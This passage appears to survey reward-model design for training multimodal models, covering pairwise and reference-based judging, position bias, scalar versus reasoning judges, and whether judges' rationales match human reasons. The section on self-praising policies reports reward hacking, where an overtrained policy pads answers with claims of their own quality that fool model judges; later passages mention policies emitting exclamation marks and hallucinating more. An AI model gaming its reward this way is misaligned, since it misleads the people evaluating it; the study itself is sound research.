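With the default of five answers, this takes 10 pairs and 20 judgments. Averaging scores keeps some information that counting wins would discard, because a 9-to-3 win raises an answer's reward more than a 7-to-6 win.

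Unlike this formula, the code in the paper's appendix judges each pair only once, always with the earlier-sampled answer first. The same arrangement distorted average rewards in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*. If the experiments used this code, any position bias in the judge added noise to the rewards.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scores on more than 5,000 answers that people had rated from 1 to 5. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

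| Judge | Without grouped comparison | With grouped comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Trained by imitation | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Grouped comparison helps every judge slightly. Reinforcement learning raises the untrained judge's correlation by only 0.02 when the judge uses grouped comparison, and not at all otherwise.

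The effect on policies is much larger. The abstract reports an average improvement of 18.1% over four models and seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for ordinary preference training with a scalar reward model. The detailed results support the second figure better than the first. Averaging all 28 of them gives these gains, in points:

| Policy training | All seven benchmarks | Without MM-SafetyBench |
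|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| PPO, scalar reward model | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, scalar reward model | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| GRPO, untrained judge | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| GRPO, judge trained by imitation | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| GRPO, judge trained with reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 10.3 |

The last three rows use grouped comparison. MM-SafetyBench, which tests whether images can lead a model to give harmful answers, accounts for 40% of the full method's total gain and almost 90% of the gain from GRPO with a scalar model. The scalar model barely helped on the other six benchmarks, which makes the full method's lead on them more striking but also suggests that the scalar baseline was weak.

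Training the judge with reinforcement learning instead of imitation adds 5.2 points, the largest step in the table. This is surprising because the same training did little to improve agreement with human ratings over the untrained judge. The rating test may not measure what matters in policy training. Or the trained judge may reward qualities that other models also score highly, which would help on the several benchmarks that use a language model to grade answers, including MM-Vet and both LLaVA-Bench sets.

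With Qwen2-VL-7B as the policy, performance rose almost linearly with the number of answers per prompt within the range tested, but only with the trained judge and grouped comparison together. The scalar model gained little from larger groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest that extra answers help GRPO explore but also give an unreliable scorer more chances to make mistakes. The number of judgments grows faster than the benefit. Judging each pair in both orders takes 20 judgments for 5 answers and 90 for 10.

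### Policies that praise their own answers

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high rewards without doing the task better. To see what form it would take here, Zhou and colleagues trained both the judge and the policy for five passes through the data instead of the usual two. The policy began adding long passages to its answers about how good those answers were.

The answers also received very high scores on benchmarks in which GPT-4o compares responses. GPT-4o had not supplied the training rewards, but it tended to repeat the policy's praise in its own assessments. When the researchers removed the praise by hand and evaluated the answers again, the policy did worse than one trained for the normal length of time, so the extra training had made the answers worse while raising the benchmark score.

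Zhou and colleagues suggest that overtraining weakened the judge's ability to read text in images, so it relied on claims in the answer instead of checking them against the picture. This hypothesis can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o, which hadn't been overtrained, accepted the praise too. A simpler explanation is that model judges give some weight to any claim of quality in the text they read.

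Using a different model as the evaluator is therefore not enough to make a benchmark independent of the training reward, because models can share weaknesses, and a policy that learns to exploit one judge may also exploit another. Judging in both orders doesn't help, because an answer's self-praise stays in it when the order is swapped. Researchers who report gains on model-graded benchmarks should also test their policies on questions with checkable answers or with human evaluators. Removing self-assessments from the answers and grading them again is easier, but it detects only this known form of reward hacking.

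Comparing answers within a group can limit some kinds of reward hacking. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), image generators drifted towards dark images when trained to maximise scores from UnifiedReward. The drift became much weaker when the researchers converted the same reward model's scores into win rates within each group, because an image that already beats all the others gains nothing from a higher score. But if the reward model consistently prefers darker images, they will still win, so the conversion reduces the incentive to darken images without removing it.

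### Comparing with a reference

Comparing every pair of answers soon becomes impractical, especially when each judgment includes a rationale of several hundred tokens. A developer can instead compare every answer with the same reference. The table shows the number of comparisons. Each comparison takes two judgments if the developer uses both orders.

| Answers, N | All pairs, N(N − 1)/2 | One outside reference, N | Seeded elimination, 2N − 2 |
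|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 14 |
| 16 | 120 | 16 | 30 |
| 32 | 496 | 32 | 62 |

The reference can also come from the group itself, which leaves N − 1 comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one of the policy's current answers at random and compares the others with it. An answer gets a positive advantage if it beats the reference and a negative one if it loses. Because the reference comes from the same policy, wins and losses balance on average, and the reference improves as the policy does. *Open Rubric System* (2026) explains that the number of judge calls then grows linearly with N rather than quadratically. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that a shared reference gives more consistent rewards than randomly chosen pairs.

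Using a single reference answer mainly loses information about how the other answers compare with each other. In the example with four answers, if B is the reference, A wins and both C and D lose, so C and D get the same reward although C is better. If D is the reference, the other three all win and get the same reward. With eight answers, a random reference is the best or worst of the group a quarter of the time, and the other seven then all get the same reward, even from a perfect judge.

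If each candidate is compared with a reference response that always occupies the second slot, a bias toward the first slot helps every candidate equally. More candidates then beat the reference, so the verdicts separate them less well, and a judge with a strong enough bias would declare every candidate a winner.

The ranking can also depend on which reference the developer picks. Xu and colleagues found this when they ranked 20 language models by win rate against a single baseline. When they compared every model with every other instead, the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of human preferences, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The same problem could affect answers within a group, since an answer may beat the reference because of some peculiarity of that reference but lose to most of the other answers.

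ArenaRL directly compares several ways of choosing which pairs of answers to judge. It trains text agents to plan trips, using groups of eight answers. One method compares each candidate with a single reference, the answer the policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token. The judge scores both answers in each comparison, so this method gives a rough ranking of the candidates instead of only wins and losses. The last column is the trained agent's average win rate against a fixed set of answers from stronger models.

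| Method | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| One reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Comparing each answer with one reference provides most of the improvement with a quarter of the comparisons. Seeded elimination recovers nearly all the rest. It ranks the answers against the reference, then runs a knockout tournament. The top-ranked answer meets the lowest-ranked, and so on, which keeps two strong answers from meeting in the first round, where one would be eliminated and receive a low reward. A double-elimination tournament with random initial pairings used about as many comparisons but reached only 30.2%.

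RRC keeps a larger set of references, which an earlier, fixed version of the policy writes in advance. An answer's reward is the number of references it beats. With an 8B judge, this gave 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as counting wins within the group (38.7%). Eight or 16 references were enough for most of the gain, and with 256 performance levelled off or fell slightly. But this method saves comparisons only when the group is large. Judging eight answers against eight references takes 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair of answers.

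*IRPM* (2026) trains a generative judge to score single answers, like J1's single-answer judge, so policy training needs no comparisons. The reward for training the judge compares a group of its judgments of the preferred answer with a group of its judgments of the rejected one.

### GenAlign

*GenAlign* (ICML 2026) addresses position bias and the number of comparisons in one system for multimodal models. Its judge follows a rubric and writes a critique with its verdict. The judge learns through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, together with what the abstract calls an "online position debiasing mechanism".

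For policy training, GenAlign compares answers with a reference that changes over time and smooths the resulting advantages. The stated aims are to reduce computation and prevent unstable updates caused by "variance collapse". A single reference can cause this instability because, when nearly every answer beats it, normalisation gives the few losing answers outsized advantages. R1-Reward's 3-sigma filter is meant to solve the same problem.

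The abstract reports the best accuracy to date on multimodal reward benchmarks. It also reports that three multimodal models improved across seven evaluations, most clearly on safety and hallucination. It gives no figures for accuracy, position bias or saved computation. The combination suits the problems above, but these claims don't show how much each part contributes.

### RankBuffer

Most ranking methods discard their judgments after each training step, even though the policy will see the same prompts again. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some of the judged answers as a scale for later ones. For each prompt, it stores a list of answers, called anchors, in order from worst to best. The list starts with four answers from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses. New answers then go through these steps:

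1. **Placement:** the judge reads all the anchors and one new answer, and decides where in the list the answer belongs. Four anchors give five possible places. The judge handles each new answer separately, so all the placements can run at once.
2. **Local ranking:** if several new answers land in the same place, the judge ranks them together in one further call.
3. **Reward:** the combined ranking becomes evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst answer to +1 for the best.
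4. **Update:** answers that fall beyond either end of the list can become new anchors. So can the middle answer of any interior place that receives at least three. The method removes interior anchors that have had no new answers next to them for three passes through the data.

Placement reduces one effect of position bias because every new answer appears in the same part of the prompt. A judge that favours the top place would put too many answers there, but it wouldn't favour one new answer over another. Local ranking shows several answers together, so their order can still affect the verdict.

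The researchers tested the method on text, using groups of eight answers and training the policy for four passes over 1,000 prompts. The average score covers four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation.

| Method | Average score | Judge calls per group | Total judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scores with GRPO | 53.1 | 7.8 | 25.0 million |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 56.4 | 25.8 | 188.3 million |
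| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 25.3 | 154.9 million |
| RRC, wins within the group | 57.7 | 26.0 | 200.8 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 9.2 | 88.8 million |

RankBuffer scores about as well as the best ranking methods with only slightly more calls than single-answer scoring. It uses 64% fewer calls and 53% fewer tokens than judging all pairs. The token saving is smaller because each placement call includes all the anchors, which is also why RankBuffer uses 3.5 times as many tokens as single-answer scoring.

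The judge in these tests returned only a position or a ranking, without a rationale. With a reasoning judge, writing would make up more of the computation, so making fewer calls would matter more than reading fewer tokens. But the judge might also write more per call when comparing five answers instead of two.

In the ablations, removing local ranking lowers the average score from 57.3 to 54.3, since answers at the same place on the scale then share a reward. Freezing the anchors after the first pass instead lowers it to 55.0. Most new anchors at the top of the scale came from the policy's own answers, which suggests that the policy was producing better answers than the original anchors.

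This could also explain why RRC's fixed references averaged only 51.6 in the same tests, below single-answer scoring, although they did about as well as comparisons within the group in RRC's own experiments. The RankBuffer tests used seven Nectar answers as the references instead of answers from an earlier version of the policy. Once a policy writes answers that beat all seven, the number of wins no longer distinguishes those answers from one another.

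Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the training rewards and graded all four benchmarks, so the scores may partly reflect how well each policy learned that model's preferences. This doesn't affect the cost figures. The comparison between ranking methods is fairer than the comparison with the untrained policy because all the methods used the same judge.

For multimodal models, the saving depends on whether the judge compares text or images. RankBuffer could work much as it does here if the answers are text about one photograph, because the anchors are text too. If the answers are generated images, the judge must process every anchor image for each placement. With 7.5 anchors, the average by the end of the text experiment, placing eight new images would take 68 image readings, compared with 56 for judging all 28 pairs once. Because the anchors come before the new answer in RankBuffer's prompt, the judge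 could store its states for them and reuse them. Placement would then need only about 16 image readings, compared with 35 for judging all pairs with stored states.

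## Reasoning judges compared with scalar reward heads

A scalar reward head gives each answer its own score, so it needs none of these ranking methods. It also generates no text, whereas a reasoning judge that compares eight answers in both orders can easily generate 28,000 tokens. To justify the extra computation, the judge should rank answers more accurately or train better policies.

A reasoning judge might outperform a scalar reward head because it can work through a problem before choosing a response. It also keeps the output layer that the base model uses to answer questions, whereas a scalar head has to learn what to reward from preference pairs alone. However, a reasoning judge can make a mistake in its written steps, a risk that a scalar head avoids by not writing any.

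### Six designs on the same data

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the designs using R1-Reward's 200,000 preference pairs and the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the designs that needed it. The last two columns are categories within Multimodal RewardBench.

| Design | VL-RewardBench, macro average | Multimodal RewardBench | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
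| Scalar head | 75.6% | 64.5% | 49.3% | 42.9% |
| Critique, then score | 62.8% | 63.9% | 52.3% | 78.5% |
| Generative judge, untrained | 53.1% | 64.4% | 59.6% | 77.6% |
| Generative judge, verdict only | 73.1% | 69.3% | 55.5% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning judge, supervised stage only | 64.1% | 72.5% | 57.4% | 95.7% |
| Reasoning judge, full training (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 99.6% |

The scalar head leads R1-Reward by 4.2 points on VL-RewardBench but trails it by 17.7 on Multimodal RewardBench. Coding and safety, two of that benchmark's seven equally weighted categories, account for 12.4 of those 17.7 points. R1-Reward also leads in the other five, by an average of about 7 points.

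The middle rows help separate the effect of rationales from that of reinforcement learning. Training a judge to imitate GPT-4o's rationales, instead of just naming the winner, lowers its VL-RewardBench score by 9.0 points but raises its Multimodal RewardBench score by 3.2, with nearly all of that gain in safety. Reinforcement learning then adds 7.3 points on VL-RewardBench and 9.7 on Multimodal RewardBench, where the coding score rises by 22. Most of R1-Reward's strength therefore comes from reinforcement learning, though it still scores slightly lower on VL-RewardBench than the judge that only names a winner. The table has no verdict-only judge trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training would have worked without rationales.

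Zhang, Yang and colleagues believe that generative judges do better on safety and coding mainly because of knowledge already in the base model, and that a scalar head could match them if it had suitable training data. Their other results support this for safety. The scalar head's 42.9% is below chance, while the untrained judge scores 77.6%, so the head seems to have learned the wrong preference from these pairs. Heads trained on other datasets score as high as 97.7%.

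Coding is harder to explain this way. The best coding score from any single dataset is 57.2%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of coding examples. But R1-Reward, trained on the same 200,000 pairs, scores 79.6%. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the judge to use knowledge that a scalar head trained on those pairs did not use.

The comparison is less controlled than it looks. R1-Reward's scores exactly match its published results, so they probably don't come from a new training run. The judge was also trained on GPT-4o's rationales and had a second stage of training, while the scalar head was trained only on labels. The paper gives three different Multimodal RewardBench averages for a scalar head trained on this data (61.7%, 64.5% and 67.9%), but R1-Reward scores at least 14 points higher than all three.

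The scalar head's lead on VL-RewardBench is less certain because it may depend on the head's design. The paper describes the scalar head as a single linear layer, but the head's VL-RewardBench scores are identical to those from a later experiment that used two layers with a nonlinear function (SiLU) between them. In a separate test of head designs, a single layer scored 70.3%, below R1-Reward, and two layers with SiLU scored 75.6%. Three layers scored 70.8%, four 68.6% and five 72.7%. This uneven pattern suggests that scores vary by a few points from run to run. *You Only Judge Once* compares the same two heads on another model and finds an average difference of only 0.8 points.

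### BaseReward as a training reward

Zhang, Yang and colleagues then trained a larger scalar model, BaseReward, on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, about a fifth of them text only. It scores 80.9% on VL-RewardBench's macro average, about 9 points above R1-Reward, and 91.8% per pair on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, about 11 points above. On Multimodal RewardBench it scores 72.8%, which is 9.4 points below R1-Reward, but the abstract lists this benchmark as one where BaseReward sets a new record.

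The researchers also used both models to train a policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO. The prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning, and all had known answers. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, which received one of four rewards:

- **Rule:** 1 if the answer exactly matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.
- **BaseReward:** the scalar score.
- **Hybrid:** 1 for an exact match, and otherwise σ(score), which lies between 0 and 1.
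- **R1-Reward:** the sum of an answer's preference scores against the other seven, with the judge run on all 56 ordered pairs.

The last column below is the average change over all nine results in the paper.

| Reward | WildVision, win rate | LLaVA-Wild | MathVista | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.4% | 82.3 | 61.8% | – |
| Rule | 46.4% | 80.3 | 63.1% | +0.1 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4% | 82.7 | 61.2% | +0.8 |
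| BaseReward | 54.0% | 84.0 | 60.9% | +1.6 |
| Hybrid | 54.0% | 85.0 | 64.3% | +2.7 |

The rule helps with mathematics but hurts the two conversation benchmarks, WildVision and LLaVA-Wild, where exact matching is a poor measure of quality. BaseReward helps on those two but hurts mathematics, and the hybrid improves all three. R1-Reward is slightly ahead of BaseReward on MathVista and on MMBench, a general test, although the paper states that BaseReward beats it on every benchmark. Much of the training time with R1-Reward was spent waiting for its verdicts.

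This is good evidence that a scalar model can train a policy at least as well as a reasoning judge, with much less computation. It doesn't show that the scalar design is better, since BaseReward had 14 times as many preference pairs. The researchers also didn't combine R1-Reward with the rule, which added about a point to BaseReward's average and might have helped R1-Reward too.

The hybrid formula can reward a wrong answer almost as much as a correct one, a weakness that these results don't show. For example, a wrong answer with a score of 3 receives a reward of σ(3), or 0.95. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, a uniform upward shift would bring the reward for every wrong answer close to 1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps scores near zero but dropped it because it lowered accuracy. The balance between correctness and BaseReward's preferences therefore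 depends partly on the arbitrary overall level of its scores.

### Reading all the answers at once

An ordinary scalar head never compares answers directly. The model in *You Only Judge Once* does, without writing anything. Its input is the image or video, the question and all N answers, with a special token between answers. A small network turns the model's internal state at the last token of each answer into a score. Training uses the cross-entropy loss

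loss = −log [ exp(r_best) / (exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_N)) ]

where r_best is the score of the answer that people ranked first. If the best of four answers scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, the model gives the best one a probability of 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. With two answers, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

The cross-entropy loss trains the model only to pick the best answer, not to order the rest, although GRPO uses all the scores. A loss based on the full ranking (Plackett–Luce) averaged 63.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for cross-entropy.

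Two versions of the model were trained on the same 73,000 examples, one reading the answers together and the other reading each separately, to test whether reading them together helps. On the two new benchmarks, the model has to pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Base model | Answers read | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | New image benchmark | New video benchmark | Average of six |
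|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | together | 62.1% | 73.8% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 64.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | separately | 57.7% | 61.9% | 41.2% | 37.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | together | 63.6% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 47.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | separately | 67.4% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 63.0% |

With both base models, reading the answers together is 7 to 11 points better than reading them separately at picking the best of four. The evidence on pairs is mixed, because the version of Qwen3-VL-4B that reads answers separately does better on all three pairwise image benchmarks. The two versions also use different losses when there are more than two answers, so the gain on sets of four may not come entirely from reading the answers together.

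The final Molmo2-4B model, trained on 436,000 examples, averages 71.2% over the six benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for R1-Reward and 69.5% for GPT-5 as a prompted judge. But on the new image benchmark it scores 62.5%, barely above its own base model as a judge (61.7%) and well below GPT-5 (87.1%). GPT-5 wrote some of the answers in that benchmark, so a preference for its own writing could explain part of its score. In the benchmark's reasoning category, R1-Reward scores 65.0% and the joint model 55.0%, though on only 80 items.

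With four answers, joint reading also takes about a quarter as long as separate scoring on video and half as long on images. The saving comes mostly from reading the image or video only once, while the separate version in this comparison rereads it for every answer. Software that stores the model's internal states could avoid that rereading. In the earlier example of eight answers about a 1,000-token image, joint reading and separate scoring with stored states would both process 3,500 tokens, compared with 11,200 for separate scoring without them, so the more distinctive benefit of joint reading is that the model can compare the answers.

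The researchers used the model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, having it score four answers to each prompt. The policy's WildVision win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 92.4 to 97.0. With a scalar model that scored answers separately, the best policy reached 55.8% on WildVision and 91.6 on LLaVA-Bench. Two of the four policies trained with the scalar model showed severe reward hacking. One answered every prompt with a string of exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

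The paper attributes the instability to scoring answers in isolation. However, none of the four runs used the joint model's combination of full fine-tuning, learning rate and penalty for drifting from the starting model. In both failed runs, that penalty had less than half the weight it had in the joint model's run. BaseReward also scores answers in isolation, and its policy improved on most benchmarks, so scoring in isolation doesn't always cause instability. GPT-4 graded the conversation benchmarks, so it's unclear whether the policies improved or learned to write answers that models rate highly.

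### Whether order still matters

Position bias can return when a model reads four answers together, because the first answer gets the same score it would have received alone, while the fourth is scored using the other three as context. Moving an answer from first to last therefore changes the information the model uses to score it.

The researchers shuffled the answers at random during training to prevent position bias, but they don't report testing the model with the answers swapped or training a version without shuffling. Shuffling probably helps but may not be enough, since JudgeLM was trained on both orders and still changed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs when the answers were swapped.

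Researchers could easily run a swap test by having the model read each group forwards and in reverse, then counting how often the top answer changes. Averaging the two sets of scores would also reduce any bias, but it would halve the speed advantage.

A joint score can also depend on which other answers are present, even if their order has no effect. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* calls this candidate-set sensitivity. Judges trained on pairs can have particular trouble with larger sets. On the new image benchmark, R1-Reward is 40.0% accurate when it chooses directly among four answers, but 58.8% accurate when it judges all six pairs and the answer with the most wins is chosen. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model, is more accurate when it chooses among all four together (67.5%) than when it judges pairs (60.8%).

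### RationalRewards

In image generation, some reasoning reward models do better than scalar ones. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 80,000 preference pairs with labels but no explanations. They had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, write a comparison of each pair that justified its label. The same model then read each comparison without the label, and the researchers kept the 72% from which it could recover the human preference. Finally, the larger model used each remaining comparison as a guide for assessing the two images separately.

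The smaller judge learned to write both kinds of assessment without seeing the label. When it scores a single image, it gives separate marks from 1 to 4 for following the instructions, visual quality, the accuracy of any text in the image and, for edits, preserving the rest of the original. It can therefore supply a reward for each image without comparing pairs.

The researchers trained several generators using this judge, an untrained Qwen3-VL-32B judge, and scalar reward models (MultiReward for image generation and EditReward for editing).

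| Reward | FLUX.1-dev, generation | SD-3.5-Medium, generation | Qwen-Image, generation | FLUX.1 Kontext, editing | Qwen-Image-Edit, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 | 3.52 | 4.27 |
| Scalar model | 60.1 | 62.6 | 75.6 | 3.66 | 4.25 |
| Untrained 32B judge | 66.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 3.67 | 4.25 |
| RationalRewards | 70.3 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 3.84 | 4.38 |

RationalRewards gives the best result for every generator. Its advantage in image generation is large, but MultiReward is a weak baseline that made two of the three generators worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues observe that MultiReward's scores hardly differ between images from strong generators. EditReward is a fairer comparison because RationalRewards learned editing from 30,000 of EditReward's preference pairs. RationalRewards has a smaller advantage in editing, where EditReward does as well as the untrained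 32B judge, so written reasoning without preference training gave no advantage over a scalar head.

Accuracy is closer still when the models share a base. Built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RationalRewards scores 62.3% on image generation in Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3, a scalar model on the same base. On editing, RationalRewards scores 68.5% and EditReward 67.2%, although EditReward's score covers only single-image edits. With 1,000 pairs per task, either difference could be due to chance. RationalRewards also takes its criteria from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which could help it on that benchmark.

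As a control, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained their 8B judge to imitate assessments that Qwen3-VL-32B wrote without the human labels. This version scored 57.4% on image generation, compared with 64.2% for the full method. They attribute the difference to how they produce rationales, but the control also removes the human preferences, which alone could explain the drop. A scalar head trained on the same 80,000 pairs would have been a better comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

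A judge's written criticism can guide changes to a prompt in a way that a single score can't. If RationalRewards gives an image less than 3 on any criterion, it suggests a revised prompt and the generator tries again. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 4.01 with this loop, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning alone. The judge's part took about 0.4 seconds per image. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 4.01 comes from the original generator or the one already trained with reinforcement learning. On a test of physically realistic editing, the loop raised the original generator's score from 41.1 to 48.1, while rewriting the prompt without looking at a first attempt raised it to 45.3.

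### General models as judges

A developer could also skip reward training and prompt a strong general model. The next table gives accuracy on the image-generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues measured most of the prompted judges, but the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* (2026).

| Judge | Design | Accuracy |
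|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | prompted | 50.4% |
| HPSv3, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | scalar head | 60.2% |
| RationalRewards, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | trained to reason | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | prompted | 59.4% |
| RationalRewards, on Qwen3-VL-8B | trained to reason | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | prompted | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | prompted | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | prompted | 75.1% |

The base model matters more here than the choice between a scalar head and a rationale. Preference training adds 5 to 12 points to a small model, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score higher than the trained small models with only a prompt. Adding the rubrics from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* raises Gemini 3.1 Pro to 78.9%. These results are from May 2026, so newer models may do better. Specialised training can still make up for a smaller base model, since MJ1 scores 80.2% with a much smaller one.

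General models have their largest advantage over trained judges in visual reasoning. On problems with text-only answers, GPT-5 scores 83.8%. UnifiedReward, a trained 7B judge, scores 55.1%, only 1.4 points above its base model.

Accuracy during policy training would probably be lower than these averages. Hu and colleagues found that judges do worse when both images come from the same generator, which is the case in reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is right on 70.4% of these pairs, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different generators. Strong judges also have biases unrelated to position. In visual reasoning, GPT-5 is right 88.2% of the time when people prefer an answer with images over one without, but 38.9% of the time when they prefer the text-only answer.

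### Training data, base models and overlap

Larger training sets don't reliably produce better reward models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a scalar head on 63,000 text-only pairs that averaged 71.5% over the three multimodal benchmarks, while another they trained on 2 million pairs with images averaged 64.0%. The number of pairs alone therefore doesn't measure BaseReward's advantage in training data.

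Some training data also overlaps with the benchmarks. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that 326 of 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a public preference dataset about hallucination. Models trained on RLAIF-V score about 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for other models, but they do no better on the remaining pairs. An 18-point advantage on the overlapping pairs, about a quarter of the benchmark, would raise the overall score by almost 5 points.

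BaseReward and the joint model were both trained on RLAIF-V, so their VL-RewardBench scores are probably too high. When the joint model's training set grew from 73,000 to 436,000 examples, its VL-RewardBench score rose from 62.1% to 82.2%, but its Multimodal RewardBench score fell from 73.8% to 73.2%. Overlap between the training data and VL-RewardBench may explain part of this difference. Overlap matters less in the comparison of six designs, because the scalar head and R1-Reward were trained on the same pairs. MM-RLHF-RewardBench favours all of these models, because their training data includes the collection from which the benchmark was drawn.

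Newer reward models are also hard to compare fairly with scalar models because they often start from stronger base models. *RubricRM* (2026) trains generative judges on Qwen3.5 models and compares them with EditReward, which uses the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Think Before You Score* (2026) accounts for this difference by also testing its own Qwen3.5-9B base model with the same scoring method but no reward training. *CheckDistill* (2026), which scores each edited image separately, avoids a different problem by testing on benchmarks that share no data with its training set.

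Even a fair accuracy test may not identify the reward model that trains the best policy. Hu and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between a prompted judge's score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selects in best-of-eight sampling. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found no such relationship for scalar heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models. Two heads with similar benchmark accuracy differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. A third, retrained on the policy's own mistakes, scored lower on every reward benchmark but reduced hallucination in the selected captions by 5.1 points. The prompted judges differ widely in general ability, which would affect both their benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they select. Heads on the same frozen model differ mainly in what they have learned to reward, and those differences can be lost in a benchmark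 average.

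## Whether the written reasoning supports the verdict

Benchmark accuracy shows how often a judge picks the right answer, but not why. A rationale is meant to give those reasons so that a reader can check the verdict. This works only if the reasons are sound and the verdict follows from them.

Suppose a photograph shows two cups on a table. Answer A counts two cups, answer B counts three, and people prefer A. The judge's rationale can fail in three ways:

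- The verdict contradicts it. The judge writes that A has the right count, then picks B.
- It reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The judge picks A because its sentences are shorter, without counting the cups.
- It describes something that isn't in the image. The judge picks A for including the red cup behind the kettle, but the photograph has no red cup and no kettle.

A checker can find a contradiction between the reasoning and the verdict from the judge's output alone, as R1-Reward's agreement reward does. It also needs the correct reason to recognise a wrong one, and the image to find an invented detail.

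### Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how many of the reasons people gave for a preference also appear in a judge's rationale. They call this rationale consistency. Their main test uses 1,000 text pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences, and works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' explanation into single points. It keeps specific criticisms and drops vague ones such as "overall poor". Each pair has three to seven points.
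2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict.
3. Another model matches the human points to the judge's reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that is too vague to locate the problem scores 0.
4. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad reason can't cover several. The score is the sum of the matches divided by the number of human points.

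In one example, a user asks for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts noted that answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly pick B. The reasons from o3 match three of the experts' four points, for a score of 75%. The reasons from o3-mini include B's emoji and heading, "Under 100 Characters", but o3-mini never checks the length of A's adverts, and it scores 0%.

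Across the whole test, too, the two models have similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

A low score doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, because the experts listed only the problems they noticed, and a judge gets no credit for a valid reason the experts left out. The measure is more useful for comparing judges than for deciding whether one rationale is sound. Wang and colleagues call high accuracy with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means a model behaves well in training to hide different goals, and these tests don't measure hidden goals.

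### Adding the reasons to the reward

Wang and colleagues then trained text judges with GRPO, using this reward:

Reward = Outcome × Rationale

Outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Rationale is a score called average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is

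(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42

If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16.

The next table compares this reward with one for correct verdicts alone. A different group of annotators wrote the reasons for the creative-writing pairs.

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
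| Verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, but fell below 0.1% when the reward also covered the reasons. A verdict-only reward gives the judge no incentive to keep checking the answers carefully. The gain hardly carried over to creative writing, although rewarding reasons did prevent the decline there.

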